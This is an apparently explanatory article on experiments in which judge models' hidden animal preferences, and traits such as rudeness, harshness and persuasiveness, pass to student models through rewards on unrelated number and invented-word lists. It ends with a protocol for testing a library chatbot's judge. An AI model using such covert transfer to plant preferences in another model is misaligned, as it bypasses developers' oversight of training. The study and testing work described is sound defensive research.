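The judge's animal affected its scores in 45 of the 46 conditions. With invented words, judges favoured strings containing letters from their animal's name. With numbers, judges favoured larger or smaller values depending on their animal, but this was unrelated to the animals' real sizes.

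These score differences may come less from the judge liking an animal than from the animal's name being in the prompt. Changing "You love" to "You hate" left most of the number preferences in place. Kim and Choi retrained students in six conditions and found transfer in five with "love", three with "hate" and two with "You have read about". A judge told to hate an animal could therefore still move a student towards it.

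Another test named both animals in each prompt and swapped only the attitudes, as in "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and its reverse. The differences in scores fell to a fifth or less of their earlier size. Training Llama with these judges in two conditions gave an average S of +0.018, which was not clearly different from zero. Judges fine-tuned on comparisons that named both animals had the intended preference, but their students did not acquire it.

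The second stage depends on the student. Across 35 conditions, the overlap between what the judge favoured and what moved the student towards the animal correlated with the final transfer at 0.49. In some conditions the overlap was negative at the start. For example, the lists that an elephant judge favoured would push the student towards tigers.

The overlap can grow, shrink or reverse during training, because the student's lists change. Measurements taken before training therefore predicted poorly which conditions would show clear transfer. A rule based on the initial overlap was right 57% of the time, while always predicting no clear transfer would have been right 61% of the time.

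### Removing the difference between the judges

To check that the scores caused the gap between paired students, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list. They split each student's reward into a shared part *c*, the average of the two judges' scores, and a part *s*, half the difference between them. The students then trained on:

reward = c + α × s

Each student gets its own judge's score when α is 1, but both get the same average score when α is 0, so neither judge's preference can then favour its own student. The table gives S for two sloth and lemur conditions with Llama, each with eight pairs of runs.

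| Lists and source of preference | Usual scores | Difference removed | Difference doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words, fine-tuned judges | +0.073 | −0.034 | +0.118 |
| Numbers, prompted judges | +0.089 | +0.004 | +0.045 |

Without the difference in reward, S was no longer clearly different from zero in either condition. The students still changed about as much overall and followed the format as often, so the training was still working. The result partly follows from the design, since two students that receive the same reward should not differ consistently, but it rules out another cause, such as an accidental difference in how the researchers ran the paired students. Doubling the difference in reward did not clearly increase transfer.

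The order of the scores seems to matter more than their exact values. Replacing each group's eight scores with fixed ranks hardly changed S in the same two conditions. A judge that wrote whole numbers from 0 to 5 would lose some of the order because many scores would be tied. This might weaken the transfer, but Kim and Choi did not test written scores.

### Judges from another family

The researchers also had Qwen judges score Llama's lists and Llama judges score Qwen's. None of the 46 conditions showed clear transfer. The average S was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.005, compared with 0.016 when the judge was a copy of the student's own model. Larger judges from both families, with 8 billion parameters, also produced no clear transfer in 16 tests.

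These judges' scores still depended on their favourite animal, but they favoured different lists from the ones the student's own model favoured. For the same lists and animals, the effect of the preference on another model's scores had a correlation of at most 0.12 with its effect on the student's own model's scores. The process usually failed at the second of the four stages.

Aden-Ali and colleagues found that preference pairs selected with one model could influence students from other families. Their method picks the most useful pairs from a large existing collection and subtracts the neutral score, whereas Kim and Choi's judges had to score whatever the student wrote. Different models may also respond to more of the same patterns in ordinary prose than in invented words or numbers. Using a judge from an unrelated family is a sensible precaution for the library, but a preference could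 still pass to the student.

### How large the effect is

S averaged 0.035 in the 18 clearest conditions, including the one that just missed the 5% threshold. Since S is half the gap between the students, the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differs between them by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or about 1.07. If one student were equally likely to name a sloth or a lemur, its partner would name the sloth about 51.7% of the time.

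The students' actual choices barely changed. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 conditions and found that choices moved toward the judge's preference in two, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither result was clear after correcting for the 12 tests. Some shifts affected a form of the name that the student seldom used in its answers. For example, a student might become more likely to write "warbler" with a capital letter but less likely to write the plural.

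More training might not increase the effect. In one condition that ran for 160 steps instead of 80, S peaked at 0.100 near step 48 and then fell to 0.018. However, measuring the students at higher numerical precision gave values 1.3 to 5 times as large in eight conditions. These experiments show that a judge's scores can pass on a preference, but they give little idea of how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

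### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits that a developer would want to avoid. In one pair of judges, one judge's prompt said that it loved being rude and the other's said that it loved being polite. Other pairs differed in whether they preferred harsh or gentle answers, or persuasive or neutral ones. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Kim and Choi then measured how likely the students were to answer questions about their own style with statements such as "I am harsh".

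Each of the 12 conditions had 40 pairs of runs. The table gives the average transfer at the end of training divided by its standard deviation across those pairs. A large value means the effect was consistent from run to run, even if it was small.

| Student and lists | Rude over polite | Harsh over gentle | Persuasive over neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, invented words | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.10 |
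| Llama, numbers | −0.01 | +0.10 | +0.51 |
| Qwen, invented words | +0.20 | +0.95 | +0.42 |
| Qwen, numbers | −0.57 | +0.62 | −0.41 |

The six values above 0.4 or below -0.4 are statistically clear. Four show students moving towards the judge's preference and two show them moving away from it. In one of those two cases, a judge that preferred rude answers made students describe themselves as more polite. Qwen also moved clearly towards rudeness partway through training on invented words, but by the end the effect was no longer clear.

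The initial overlap was a better predictor here than it was for animals. The three conditions with the least overlap, all with Llama, never showed transfer, and the other nine started in the direction the overlap predicted. The overlap did not predict the two later reversals.

Kim and Choi call the results a safety risk because rudeness and harshness appeared in the students' answers. Those answers were the probabilities that the students assigned to possible descriptions of themselves. The choices implied by these probabilities moved towards the judge's preference in three conditions, by at most one percentage point. They did not test whether the students were ruder or harsher in replies to users, so the practical risk is still unknown.

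### A protocol for testing a judge

Suppose the library plans to train its chatbot on a judge's choices between pairs of answers. Staff want to know whether a preference for e-books would pass to the chatbot through choices that have nothing to do with e-books. They could run this test:

1. Set up two copies of the judge with the same rubric. One prompt adds "You like e-books. You dislike printed books." and the other reverses the two attitudes. Both prompts then mention the same things.
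2. Have the chatbot write pairs of answers to questions about opening hours, fines and room bookings. Remove any pair that mentions either kind of book, and have both judges label the rest in both orders.
3. Train two students from the same starting weights, with the same pairs and settings. One uses the first judge's labels and the other uses the second's.
4. Repeat the training with different random seeds, keeping the seed the same within each pair of students.
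5. Ask every student about e-books and printed books, and compare the answers within each pair.

This design doesn't need a separate step to reverse labels, because the two students already get opposite labels where the judges disagree and the same labels where they agree. Magistrali and colleagues reversed every label, which suits number lists because no list is better than another. Doing so with the library's answers would also teach a student to prefer wrong opening hours.

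To check the set-up, staff could also train some pairs of students on labels where the same coin toss settles each disagreement for both. A consistent gap between the students in these pairs would indicate a mistake.

The number of repeats matters because random differences between runs can be larger than the effect. For a typical Llama condition in Kim and Choi's study, S had a standard deviation of 0.046 across pairs of runs. A researcher would need about 14 pairs of students to have an 80% chance of detecting an average S of 0.035 ((2.8 × 0.046 / 0.035)² ≈ 14). Eight pairs would be enough only if the effect were larger or varied less between pairs.

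Staff can analyse the results with a sign-flip test. If the judge's preference makes no difference, each gap between paired students is equally likely to be positive or negative. Eight pairs have 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of signs. If all eight gaps are in the direction of the judge's preference, only that pattern and its opposite are as extreme, so the p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. If only the smallest gap is in the other direction, the p-value is 4/256, or 0.016.

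Staff should ask the chatbot direct questions, such as which format it prefers, and also make ordinary requests for something to read. Feng and colleagues recommend both because many of their student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but mentioned the target animal in everyday answers. Staff should also reverse the order of any options, and count what the chatbot says as well as measure probabilities.

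This protocol tests whether a planted preference can pass through the library's training process. It does not show whether the judge already prefers e-books, which staff can test more directly by changing only the format mentioned in an answer. If the students show no consistent gap, the confidence interval around the average shows how large an effect the test could have missed. The library should repeat the test if it changes the judge, the chatbot's underlying model or the training settings, including β.
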